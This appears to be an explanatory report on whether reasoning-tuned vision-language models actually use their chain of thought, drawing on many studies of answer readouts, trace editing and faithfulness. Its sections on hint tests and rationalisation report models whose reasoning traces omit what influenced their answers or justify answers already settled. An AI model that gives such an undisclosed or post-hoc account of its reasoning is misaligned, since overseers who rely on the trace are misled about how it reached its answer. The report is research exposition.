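# Do reasoning-tuned vision-language models use their chain of thought to look at the image?

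## What is being asked, and of which models?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text as input and answers in text. Many recent VLMs write out a long stretch of working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer a question about an image. Researchers disagree about whether this trace steers the model's use of the image and settles the answer, or only accompanies an answer the model would have given anyway.

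Suppose someone shows a reasoning-tuned vision-language model a photograph of a toy shelf and asks how many red objects are on it. The model writes several hundred words in which it goes along the shelf from left to right, lists a red car and a red brick, considers whether an orange ball should count, writes "let me check the image again", and answers four. It may have used the image throughout, as the text suggests. But four may already have been its most likely answer before it wrote anything, or it may have taken what it needed from the image in the first few sentences and then counted from what it had written.

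Reasoning traces routinely include remarks about checking. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) found reflective markers such as "wait" in 93% of traces from the reasoning model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and 97% of traces from the 235-billion-parameter model in the same family. A later section covers experiments on whether models look at the image again after such remarks.

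### How a picture gets into the text

A VLM usually has three parts: a vision encoder, a small adapter network and a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into square patches and turns each one into a vector (a list of numbers). The adapter converts these vectors into image tokens, which are in the format the language model uses for words. The language model receives the image tokens in one sequence with the question's text tokens (words or pieces of words).

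Qwen2.5-VL, a model family from Alibaba that appears in many of the experiments, divides an image into patches 14 pixels on a side. Its adapter then merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token (*Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2026). Each image token therefore covers 28 by 28 pixels, and a photograph of 1,120 by 840 pixels becomes 40 × 30 = 1,200 tokens. The newer Qwen3-VL also merges patches two by two. It also feeds features from three levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

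The language model then produces its output one token at a time, drawing on earlier tokens through attention. At each layer, the model computes a query vector q for the current token and compares it with the key vector k of each earlier token. Each earlier token gets a weight proportional to exp(q·k/√d), where d is the number of entries in each vector, and the weights add up to one. The model then uses these weights to average the earlier tokens' value vectors. Several attention heads do this in parallel. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 heads in each of 28 layers, so each generated token has 784 separate sets of weights, which researchers try to summarize in one figure for "attention to the image".

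A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) points out that when the image comes first, the question second and the generated text last, information can pass from the image to the question, and from both to the generated text, but never the other way. The states of the image tokens therefore cannot depend on the question. If the question is about the red objects on a shelf, the model encodes the whole shelf without using the word "red", and any processing specific to red objects has to happen at the question tokens or later.

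The states of the image and question tokens also stay fixed once the model has processed them. The model keeps their keys and values in a store, the key-value cache, and every later token reads from it. When a VLM "looks at the image again", then, nothing reopens the picture. A newly generated token puts attention weight on stored image tokens, with a new query, and may extract something that earlier tokens did not. (Models with zoom tools are an exception, since they can crop the picture and encode the crop afresh.)

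### How a model learns to write a trace

Qwen3-VL is a good example because its developers published the training recipe and released the model in matched instruct and thinking versions. An instruct model is trained to follow instructions, while a thinking model is trained to write long reasoning traces. Both versions of Qwen3-VL start from the same pretraining. The instruct version is then fine-tuned on ordinary answers, and the thinking version on answers with the reasoning written out.

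About half of the written-trace examples involve images or video, and half are pure text. The Qwen team removed visual mathematics problems that a language model could solve without seeing the picture, as well as responses that reached the wrong result or showed clear signs of guessing. The team also trained the smaller models to imitate a stronger one, a step called distillation. This step used only text, but the team reports that it improved reasoning on multimodal tasks as well. Some of the skill shown in these models' traces about pictures therefore came from text-only training.

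In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model attempts about 30,000 problems in mathematics, coding, logic, visual puzzles and locating things in images. It earns a reward when a rule or a program confirms the solution. This kind of reward is appealing because nobody has to grade the working. But if the reward depends on the final answer, a trace that led to the answer earns as much as one that merely came before it, and a false sentence about the picture doesn't reduce the reward as long as the answer is right.

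Matched versions of a model let researchers study what the reasoning training changed. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen3-VL instruct and thinking models at 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and does the same with InternVL3.5, a family that offers thinking as a mode. Shi and colleagues add pairs from the Kimi-VL and ERNIE-4.5-VL families. They also compare two reasoning models, OpenVLThinker-7B and VL-Rethinker-7B, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model both were fine-tuned from.

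These comparisons are less controlled than they look. Both versions of Qwen3-VL share the same pretraining, which already included more than 12 million long worked solutions paired with images, and the instruct model will write a reasoning trace on request. The two versions differ only in the last phase of training, so we can infer little from comparing them about a model that was never trained on reasoning traces.

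Nearly all of the internal evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. Shi and colleagues excluded closed models because those models do not support the intervention, which inserts new material into a half-written trace. Experiments on attention need even deeper access. Several of the most informative experiments prompted instruct models to think step by step, so it matters which model and version produced each result.

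### Three routes from the picture to the answer

The architecture allows a model to get from the red objects on the shelf to the answer "four" in three ways. A model can combine them, and it may favour different ones for different kinds of question.

The model may already have encoded the relevant visual information by the time it finishes reading the question, which this report calls early encoding. The question tokens attend to the image tokens and store what is relevant in their own states, which later tokens can read. Kaduri and colleagues found a case of this in InternVL2-76B, a model without reasoning training. They asked it to describe 80 photographs and blocked the generated text from attending to the image (an attention knockout, which a later section explains). The descriptions still named the prominent objects, and their overlap score with the model's normal descriptions was 0.4,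 against a practical ceiling of about 0.8. When they blocked the question tokens from attending to the image instead, the score fell to zero. The few tokens of the question "describe the image" had come to hold a rough summary of the picture.

How much image information reaches the answer through the question tokens depends on the question. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, had Qwen3-VL-4B answer in a single word and replaced the stored states of the question tokens with states computed from a different image. When the question was about where one object lay relative to another, the answer followed the replaced question tokens in 98% of cases with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. When the question was about what an object was, the answer followed the untouched image tokens in 100% of cases with synthetic images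 and 97% with photographs, because the last token before the answer got its information directly from the image tokens. The paper calls the first pattern "text-mediated", but "text" here means the user's prompt, as the model produced no reasoning trace.

The second possibility is that the model writes facts about the image into its trace and reasons from them. For example, it writes "a red car on the left, a red brick beside it", and later tokens count from those words. The trace then helps only with what it records. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, give the example of a model that correctly says a yellow star is in the lower left quadrant. If it is then asked how many green objects are in that quadrant, it cannot work from its earlier answer, which didn't include any green objects.

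Osaka and colleagues' experiments on counting coloured shapes are similar to the toy shelf example. Their main model was Qwen2.5-VL-32B-Instruct, an instruct model rather than a thinking one, which they told to reason in at most 120 words. Accuracy fell when they cut the model's access to the image before it had written down the relevant colours, but they observed no loss when they cut access afterwards. This is what one would expect if the model was by then relying on what it had written instead of the image. However, they caution that by that stage the model might also have committed to an answer or built up other internal states that carried the information, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

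The third possibility is that the model looks at the image again while reasoning. Somewhere in the trace, perhaps at "let me check the image again", the generated tokens attend to the stored image tokens and extract something new, such as a red cup that the list left out. This is how a reader would understand the phrase, and it is the only one of the three possibilities in which the model keeps returning to the image as it reasons.

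Each route predicts something different when an experimenter interferes:

| Route | If someone changes a fact in the trace | If someone cuts off the image during the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Early encoding | The answer stays the same | The answer stays the same |
| Written facts | The answer changes with it | The answer suffers only if the needed facts are not yet written |
| Fresh look | The model can catch the error | The answer suffers |

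Real models mix these idealised cases, but the cases show why "the trace matters" and "the model keeps looking" are separate claims. For a model that relies on written facts, the first is true and the second is false, because its answer depends on the trace, which already contains what it used from the image. An experimenter who edits this model's trace will report that reasoning drives the answer, another who removes the image halfway through will report that the model has stopped looking, and they can both be right.

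Salazar and colleagues identified a weak point in the table. When they blocked the model's usual path for recognising objects, the model relied on the question tokens instead and maintained its performance. So if blocking a path doesn't reduce performance, the model can work without that path but may still normally use it.

### Faithfulness and rationalisation

Papers in this literature use "faithful" in more than one sense, which explains some of their apparent disagreement. Most work starts from Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) distinction between plausible and faithful explanations, which *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) restates. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the prediction. A fluent trace about a toy shelf is almost guaranteed to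 be plausible, even if it isn't faithful.

In this report, stated reasoning is causally faithful if it produced the answer, so that changing the reasoning would change the answer. A rationalisation is a reasoning trace that justifies an answer it did not help to produce. The natural comparison is with the answer the model gives directly, without a trace, because a rationalising model should mostly give the same answer either way. Matching answers do not prove rationalisation, however, since a model can reach "four" directly on one occasion and by actually counting on another.

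A reasoning trace is visually faithful if what it says about the image is true. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) defines visual faithfulness for individual steps. It separates perception steps, which report something in the picture, from reasoning steps, which work on facts already reported, and assesses only the perception steps for faithfulness. Another VLM labels the steps. The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, agreed closely with human annotators about which steps were perception (a correlation of 0.93) but less closely about whether those steps were true (0.69), so scores of this kind are fairly noisy.

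A trace can have either property without the other. If it correctly lists four red objects, but the model had settled on four beforehand, the trace is true of the picture but still a rationalisation. If it invents a fifth red object and the model answers five as a result, the trace is false but causally faithful. Uppaal and colleagues show examples from ThinkLite-VL, a reasoning model, in which false perception steps are followed by correct answers. They suggest that the model's internal states may lead straight to the answer, bypassing the trace. But a model that relied on a false step could also reach the right answer by luck, so a false trace with a right answer is a reason to suspect rationalisation but doesn't prove it.

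### Where the tests come from

Researchers first developed the methods for models that read only text. According to Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that a biasing feature in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, could change a model's prediction without the trace mentioning it.

In the same year, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the trace itself in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a 175-billion-parameter chat model eight sets of multiple-choice questions, cut each trace off after every sentence, and asked for an answer at each point. If adding more sentences no longer changes the answer, the remaining reasoning is post hoc, meaning that it came after the conclusion was settled. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school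 science questions. The tasks ranked in much the same order when the researchers planted a mistake in the trace and let the model continue.

Two of their observations also apply to images. First, the trace comes before the answer, but that order does not establish that the trace caused the answer. Second, a model can depend on its trace without gaining much accuracy from it. On a set of logic questions, the trace had more influence than on any other task except algebra, yet accuracy rose by only about one point. Their further claim, that models above roughly 13 billion parameters become less faithful, met with more doubt. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) points out that the claim rested on evidence from a single family of models.

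Chen and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, applied the hint test to reasoning-trained models. They put the answer in the question, for instance as the opinion of a Stanford professor, kept the cases in which the model had used the hint, and checked whether the trace acknowledged it. It did so in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. The exact figures vary between studies. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Even in that study, about a quarter of the influenced answers came with no acknowledgement of the hint.

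A trace that leaves out a hint may still have shaped the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted sentences such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into a model's reasoning, and the outputs shifted sharply, which shows that the trace affected them. Yet with the most extreme insertions, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the influence in only 5.1% of cases. Hint tests therefore measure whether a model discloses an influence, while truncation tests measure whether its answer depends on the trace. Neither kind of test had to account for an image that stays available in the key-value cache throughout, so a VLM can pass or fail them for reasons that don't apply to a text-only model. Anthropic also noted that its quiz questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought, and a model that can answer without its trace has little need to depend on it.

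## Is the answer settled before the reasoning starts?

If the model already favoured "four" before it described the toy shelf from left to right, the description may be a rationalisation. Researchers check for this by stopping a model partway through its trace and making it answer immediately. On many questions, the early answer matches the final one. The match alone isn't enough to show that the model decided first and reasoned afterwards, though several papers take it as a sign of this.

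### How an answer readout works

Suppose the options for the shelf question are A for three, B for four, C for five and D for six. The model writes its full trace, and the researcher divides it into steps. To measure how likely each answer was after step t, the researcher gives the model the image, the question and the first t steps, adds the word "Answer:", and records the probability of each option letter as the next token. Some probability always goes to other tokens, so the researcher divides each letter's probability by the sum for all four letters. If the raw values are 0.10 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.05 for C and 0.05 for D, they add up to 0.50, and the normalised probability of "four" is 0.60.

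The researcher repeats this for every step, starting at t = 0 with no trace, to produce a confidence curve. The curve can show the probability of either the correct answer or the model's final answer, and this choice matters a good deal.

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues applied the readout to 18 VLMs from the Qwen-VL and InternVL families, 12 instruct models and six thinking models. They used multiple-choice questions from MathVerse (mathematics problems with diagrams), PhyX (physics problems) and ScienceQA (science questions with pictures). In the main experiments, they asked for at most five reasoning steps of one or two sentences each, which is very short for a thinking model.

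The probability of the correct option rose over traces that ended in the right answer and fell over those that ended in a wrong one, where the probability of the chosen option stayed high or rose further. The curves for the two groups separated within the first few steps. This early separation is informative, whereas the gap at the end was guaranteed because the researchers had sorted the traces by outcome. In a check with InternVL3.5-8B in thinking mode, randomly sampled traces gave flatter curves and a weaker separation, but the same general pattern.

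The researchers also recorded the step at which each model settled on its final answer, this time with no limit on the number of steps. For questions answered correctly, the median was step 0, before any reasoning, for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and step 6 for the thinking version. The thinking version tended to settle on its wrong answers much sooner, at a median of step 1. Reasoning training does not always bring such a delay, since InternVL3.5-8B in thinking mode had a median of step 0 on the questions it answered correctly.

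One of their examples shows how an early mistake can persist. In a diagram of two crossing lines, angle 1 is 50 degrees, and the question asks for angle 2, which lies opposite and is therefore also 50 degrees. With no trace, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking chose the correct option. After a first step that only restated the problem ("Got it, let's see"), the readout had switched to 130 degrees. In the following steps, the model wrongly argued that the two angles lie side by side and add up to 180 degrees, and it answered 130. The wrong answer came before the argument for it, as in a rationalisation, but the first answer was correct, so the final answer was hardly settled from the start.

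### How often reasoning repairs an answer

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues also measured accuracy after cutting the traces at different depths. On MathVerse, the Qwen3-VL thinking models improved steadily as they received more of the trace, while the instruct models changed much less. On ScienceQA, accuracy was already high after little or no reasoning, and most models gained little from the rest of the trace.

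To summarise the difference between the first and last answers, they defined net gain:

Net gain = (wrong first answers that reasoning repairs ÷ all wrong first answers) − (right first answers that reasoning breaks ÷ all right first answers)

Suppose a model initially answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 incorrectly. Reasoning then repairs 20 of the 40 wrong answers and breaks 6 of the 60 right ones, so net gain is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Accuracy rises from 60% to 74%, or 14 points. Net gain is larger than the rise in accuracy because it weights the repair rate and the breakage rate equally, regardless of how many questions each is based on.

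MathVerse suits this measure because it presents each problem in several versions. The text-dominant version gives the conditions in words. Later versions move more of them into the diagram, and in the vision-only version even the question is part of the image. The table applies the formula to the researchers' counts for the two 8B Qwen3-VL models, with 436 problems per row.

| Problem version | Instruct: right before → after | Instruct: net gain | Thinking: right before → after | Thinking: net gain |
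|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | 62% → 78% | 0.48 | 29% → 70% | 0.56 |
| Text-lite | 62% → 74% | 0.43 | 29% → 66% | 0.48 |
| Vision-intensive | 57% → 69% | 0.33 | 29% → 65% | 0.46 |
| Vision-dominant | 59% → 68% | 0.30 | 29% → 61% | 0.39 |
| Vision-only | 35% → 58% | 0.21 | 25% → 58% | 0.35 |

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues write that gains grow towards vision-only problems for instruct models and shrink for the Qwen3-VL thinking models. The counts for this pair do not support that, since net gain falls in both columns. The improvement in plain accuracy does move in opposite directions between the two ends of the table, rising from 15 points to 23 for the instruct model and falling from 41 to 33 for the thinking model. But the instruct model's improvement drops to 9 points in between, and its final figure is large in good part because the model does so badly at first when it has to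 read the question from the picture.

The decline in net gain also doesn't necessarily show a special difficulty in reasoning about images, because lower final accuracy could account for all of it. Suppose a model's first answer carried no information about its last one, and its final accuracy was f. Reasoning would then correct a fraction f of the wrong first answers and change a fraction 1 − f of the right ones to wrong ones, so net gain would be 2f − 1. For the thinking model's final accuracies of 70% and 58%, the formula gives 0.41 and 0.17, a drop of 0.24, compared with an observed drop of 0.21.

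The thinking model's first answers are right 25% to 29% of the time on every version of the problems, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Yet the instruct model, which had the same pretraining, gets 62% of the text-dominant problems right without a reasoning trace. The thinking model may be unable to solve the problems without reasoning first. It seems at least as likely that a model trained to think before answering responds badly to a prompt that skips the thinking. In that case, the readout at t = 0 is weak evidence of what the model has worked out from the image.

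### The same pattern in text-only models

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tracked the probability of each model's own final answer on commonsense, law-school admission, science and story-based reasoning questions. They compared three instruct models, two models trained to reason with reinforcement learning (Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B), and three models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

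The final answer differed from the first one in 65% of cases for the distilled models, compared with 25% for the instruct models and 24% for the reinforcement-trained ones. Confidence stayed mostly flat in the instruct models but rose during the trace in the distilled models, often with a jump at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that the distilled models depend heavily on their reasoning, while the instruct models often use it to justify an answer they already had.

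Part of the contrast may again come from the readout. On a commonsense test with five options, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was right 19% of the time without a reasoning trace, about the rate of guessing, and 86% of the time with one. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from the model family the distilled model builds on, scored 87% without a trace. Distillation probably didn't erase that much commonsense knowledge. If the distilled model's first answers were little better than guesses, many of them would be expected to change.

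Results for the reinforcement-trained models also vary widely around their average. The trace made almost no difference to Qwen3-32B on the commonsense questions, where it scored 85% without one and 84% with one, but raised its score on the law-school test's logic puzzles from 32% to 89%.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues warn against treating a flat confidence curve as proof of rationalisation. They planted misleading cues in the prompts and looked at cases where the model adopted the suggested answer. In some distilled models, traces that never mentioned the cue raised the probability of the suggested answer step by step. In the reinforcement-trained models, confidence was high throughout, even when the trace acknowledged the cue. The shape of the curve therefore doesn't reliably show whether a trace gives the real reason for the answer.

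### Early commitment and model size

Sinha, Xiong and colleagues offer a single number for early commitment in *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. After each token of the trace they add "Therefore the answer is" and measure the probability of the correct answer. An answer may take several tokens, so they average over them:

ℓₜ(y) = (1/K) Σₖ p(yₖ | image, question, first t tokens of the trace, "Therefore the answer is", y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

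Here y is the answer and K is its length in tokens. They then compare the correct answer y* with a meaningless padding token, whose probability stays fairly stable, and average the difference over the T tokens of the trace:

EC-AUC = (1/T) Σₜ [log ℓₜ(y*) − log ℓₜ(padding)]

The name stands for "early commitment, area under the curve". A model that gives the correct answer a high probability throughout its trace scores high, and one whose confidence grows only towards the end scores low. The researchers tested six off-the-shelf models, which they prompted to reason step by step, on questions about charts (ChartQA), rendered scenes of simple objects (CLEVR) and a mixture of visual tasks (CV-Bench). These are the scores for traces the models wrote themselves:

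| Smaller → larger model | ChartQA | CLEVR | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B → 7B | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.77 | 0.98 → 0.93 |
| InternVL3.5, 4B → 8B | 0.89 → 0.24 | 0.64 → 0.22 | 0.97 → 0.56 |
| Gemma 3, 4B → 12B | 0.86 → 0.41 | 0.75 → 0.48 | 0.89 → 0.53 |

The larger model scores lower in all nine comparisons, and it still does when the researchers replace each model's own trace with a reference trace. Sinha and colleagues infer that small models often select an answer first and then write reasoning to fit it. They later penalize early confidence during training.

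The scores are safer to use as a ranking, because their size is difficult to interpret. The printed formula is a difference of logarithms, which has no upper limit, but every reported value lies between 0 and 1, so the formula cannot be the whole calculation. The scores cannot be average probabilities either, because InternVL3.5-4B scores 0.97 on CV-Bench but answers only 60% of the questions correctly.

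A deeper problem is that EC-AUC tracks only the probability of the correct answer. If a shelf holds four red objects and a model settles on "five" immediately and never changes its answer, the probability of "four" stays low. Its EC-AUC is therefore low, and it appears not to have committed early. Another model that identifies four objects immediately and then counts them to check gets a high score and appears to have committed prematurely. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers 83% of the ChartQA questions correctly when told to reply directly. For a model like that, a high probability at the start of the trace may just mean that it can read the chart.

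The relation to size is not general either. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied text-only models of the DeepSeek-R1 family, from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, on a test of general knowledge. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict the model's own final answer from its internal states. At the start of the trace, the probes were more accurate for larger models, the reverse of the pattern in the VLMs. A larger model can recall more facts, so it can reach the answer to a knowledge question sooner. Reading values off a chart requires different abilities, and the two studies tracked different answers, so neither result refutes the other.

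### When early means easy

Whether the answer is settled early depends largely on the question's difficulty. In DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues found that probes and forced answers were accurate from the beginning on general-knowledge questions, well before another language model reading the trace could tell which answer was coming. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. On a question about what people meant by "New World Order", the probe gave R1's answer a probability above 90% from the first step, but R1 then went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, R1 first favoured the answer that would be right for Python 2, then switched after its reasoning identified the question as one about Python 3.

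A similar contrast appears in thinking VLMs. In *From Perception to Integration*, Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026) tested two Qwen3.5 and two Gemma-4 models on simple visual judgments: the colour of a marked shape, which side has more dots, where one shape lies relative to another, and what a partly hidden shape is. With thinking switched off, the models averaged between 87% and 91%. They then had to combine these judgments to say which side of a picture held more red circles, with 8 to 12 partly hidden red and blue shapes on each side. Without thinking, accuracy on this task fell to 58.6%, where chance is 50%.

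Reasoning helped a great deal on the combined task. Xu and colleagues had built the pictures in pairs that differed only in which shapes were red and which were blue, so that the correct side switched. The models got both pictures of a pair right 21.0% of the time without reasoning and 61.8% with it. Neither forced answers nor probes were consistently accurate before the trace began, but both were by its last token. For this kind of question, then, the answer is not settled before the reasoning starts. It may be settled before the reasoning ends, since in many traces the correct answer was available some way before the last token.

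Some agreement between a model's first and last answers is inevitable. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct was right on 62% of the text-dominant MathVerse problems before reasoning and on 78% after. If the two answers were independent, both would be right on 48% of the problems. Both were actually right on 56%, but some excess over 48% is expected because the model is likely to get easy problems right with or without reasoning. It is also impossible to tell from an unedited reasoning trace whether a different count would have changed the answer.

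Rising confidence also doesn't settle whether the reasoning affects the answer. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues describe later steps as reinforcing an early prediction, but a step that raises the model's confidence in "four" from 60% to 95% has still changed the model's state, and may have kept later steps from overturning the answer. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of VLMs, found that traces which mention the predicted answer more often tend to end with higher confidence in it, even when it is wrong. The text can turn a mild preference for a wrong answer into a firm one, and so help cause the final mistake.

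### What the model would say if stopped

A readout shows what a model would say if it had to answer now, which can differ from the answer it would reach if it kept reasoning. In *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) cut mathematics traces from the text-only model Qwen3-32B, in thinking mode, after 10% of their length. The model was right on 34% of the problems when forced to answer there, but when it continued eight times from the same point, it reached the correct answer in at least six of the eight attempts on 70% of the problems.

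In two problems where the forced answer was wrong, the readout reflected an unfinished calculation. The first was the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on up to − 100. All eight continuations reached the correct result, −50, but the forced answer was 50 until 80% of the trace had passed. In the second, the model had to apply the function f(x) = 2ˣ four times, starting from 1, and take the square root of the result. The correct answer is 256, but the forced answer was 4, the value after two applications.

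Wang and Zhu describe such a model as knowing the answer before it can say it. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because a model that continues from 10% of the trace still has most of its reasoning left to do. It may have decided nothing at the cut and reach −50 by working out the sum afterwards. Forcing an answer can therefore miss a conclusion the model is about to reach, while letting it continue freely can make a later conclusion look as if it was already settled at the cut.

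Forcing the answer into a single letter adds another source of error. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with the answers that instruction-tuned language models wrote out in full, and found that the probabilities heavily misrepresented the written answers. The probabilities were also more sensitive to prompt format and more biased towards particular options. Researchers differ in how they word the request for an answer and where they place it. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), for example, closes the thinking section before asking for the answer, so that the request does not interrupt a thought.

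Some of these problems are reduced if the measure tracks the model's own final answer and requires that answer to remain stable. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied this approach to three reasoning models on text-only problems. They found that the answer usually stabilised at the single sentence that raised confidence the most. This happened after 13% to 23% of the trace in Gemma-4-26B and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. In many traces, the model had some confidence in other answers before that point but later dropped them. The study excluded every question the model could answer correctly without a trace, so these percentages cannot show how often an answer is fixed from the start.

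They also altered numbers in the gpt-oss-20b traces. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed one number in five before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed one in five after it. They call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it has no effect on the answer. That is a little strong, because altering half of the numbers after the boundary changed the answer in 28% of runs.

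Even after an answer stops changing, it may differ from the one the model would finally give. *VERS* (2026) stopped a reasoning model's thinking once four readouts of its answer in a row agreed. Returning that answer gave 39.5% accuracy on 387 questions, 13.7 points less than letting the model continue as usual. Stopping at the same point but letting the model write its answer normally gave 49.4%. Most of the loss therefore came from the way the answer was extracted, and only 3.9 points came from the missing reasoning.

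Methods that cut traces short to save computing time run into the same difficulty. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that most of the methods it tested on gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-4B failed mainly by stopping too soon. Xu and colleagues had more success with VLMs. Their detector cut reasoning on MMStar, a general visual benchmark, by 79% on average, while accuracy rose by about three points. For Qwen3.5-4B, however, accuracy barely changed. Stopping early produced 96 more correct answers on questions where the full trace would have run out of space, but 95 fewer on questions where the model would have finished by itself. On the second group, the reasoning that the detector cut off was, on balance, still helping the model answer correctly.

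## Does the answer depend on what the reasoning says?

Stopping a trace partway shows when the answer settles. To test whether the answer depends on the trace's content, researchers have to change that content and see whether the answer changes. The content can be true or false of the picture, whether or not the answer depends on it, so there are four possible cases. Suppose the toy shelf holds exactly four red objects: a car, a brick, a cup and a drum.

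| | The answer depends on the trace | The answer does not depend on the trace |
|---|---|---|
| **The trace is true of the image** | The model lists all four objects, counts its list and answers four. With the cup left out, it would have answered three. | The model lists all four objects and answers four, but would have answered four whatever it had written. |
| **The trace is false of the image** | The model invents a red kite, counts it and answers five. | The model invents a red kite but still answers four. |

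Anyone can check whether a trace is true by comparing it with the picture, but it takes an experiment to test whether the answer depends on the trace. Most of the disputes below are about what such experiments show.

### Giving the model the wrong reasoning

Yamaguchi, Nishida and Chijiwa, in *Rationale-Enhanced Decoding for Multi-modal Chain-of-Thought*, gave models reasoning written for a different image. They tested Gemma-3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, neither of them a thinking model, on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. The model first wrote a rationale, either a plain-text description or a scene graph (a structured list of objects, their attributes and their relations). It then received the image, the rationale and the question, and answered. In the test condition, the researchers replaced the rationale with one the model had written for another, randomly chosen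 image and question.

| What the model received with the question | Gemma-3-4B accuracy | Gemma-3-12B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Image and its own description | 41.1% | 41.8% |
| Image and a description of another picture | 41.9% | 41.8% |
| Its own description, no image | 40.2% | 37.9% |
| A description of another picture, no image | 7.4% | 16.2% |

With the image present, the wrong description lowered accuracy no more than the right one did. Accuracy collapsed with the wrong description once the image was removed, so the models could use a rationale when they had nothing else. Scene graphs showed the same pattern. They raised the 4B model's accuracy by about 4.5 points, and nearly all of that gain remained when the graph came from a different image, so hardly any of it came from information about the image in question.

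The researchers also estimated how much each input contributed to the answer. An attention weight records how strongly one token reads another, but not how much it receives. They therefore used the size of the vector that actually passes between the tokens:

contribution = ‖α · z · W‖

Here α is the attention weight, z is the state of the token being read, and W is the matrix that turns this state into the attention head's output. In a middle layer of Gemma-3-12B, the rationale contributed a large share when the model had no image, but a much smaller share when it had the image and the rationale. Because the shares add up to a fixed total, adding the image would shrink the rationale's share even if the model took as much from the rationale as before.

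Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the content of their rationales. Equal accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a model can score 41.8% in both conditions while getting different questions right. Also, a description of a kitchen is plainly irrelevant to a question about a toy shelf, so a model that normally counts from its own list might well discard the description and go back to the picture.

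### Why an unchanged answer is ambiguous

If a researcher deletes the cup from the model's list and the model still answers four, the model may never have used the list. But it may also have used its trace without the test recording an effect, either by comparing the list with the image and restoring the cup to the count, or by relying on a later sentence that still gives the total as four.

*Be Faithful When Response* (2026) uses a test of this kind. It removes one unit of reasoning at a time from a trace that led to a correct answer, gives the model the image and the rest of the trace, and counts how often the answer becomes wrong. A positive count is evidence that the answer depended on the missing unit, but a count of zero leaves all the explanations above open. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for large reasoning models, reduces this problem by inserting counterfactual reasoning and examining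 both the model's later reasoning and its answer. It counts the insertion as influential if it changes either the answer or the position the later reasoning supports.

How researchers deliver altered reasoning to a model can matter more than the alteration itself. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to change one clinical detail in a model's own reasoning about a medical scan, such as whether an abnormality is present. They also had it identify the answer the edited text implied, so they could separate answers that followed the edit from answers that merely changed. They tested two medical VLMs without long-reasoning training, LLaVA-Med (7 billion parameters) and MedGemma-4B, on closed, mostly yes-or-no questions from the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD.

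They gave the model each edited text in two ways. In one, the text appeared in the prompt after the word "Evidence", with an instruction to trust it. In the other, it filled the model's thinking section, and the model went straight to the answer.

| Model | Text given as evidence: followed / unchanged | Text placed as the model's own reasoning: followed / unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 33.3% / 63.7% | 73.5% / 23.8% |
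| MedGemma | 55.9% / 44.1% | 61.6% / 38.4% |

LLaVA-Med appears to mostly disregard its reasoning when tested with the "Evidence" prompt, but to mostly follow it when the reasoning is in the thinking section. Paraphrases that kept the clinical facts changed at most 3.3% of answers, so rewording does not explain the effect. LLaVA-Med followed the text only 16.0% of the time when the prompt introduced it as "Your own earlier finding", so telling the model that the text was its own was not enough.

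Bhowal and colleagues also replaced the scan with a plain grey image while keeping the edited text in the prompt as evidence. The share of MedGemma's answers that changed rose from 55.9% to 68.3%, so some of the previously unchanged answers had held because the model still had the scan. For LLaVA-Med the share rose by only 2.4 points. This is less surprising because LLaVA-Med answered just 57% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, so it had little visual evidence to set against the text.

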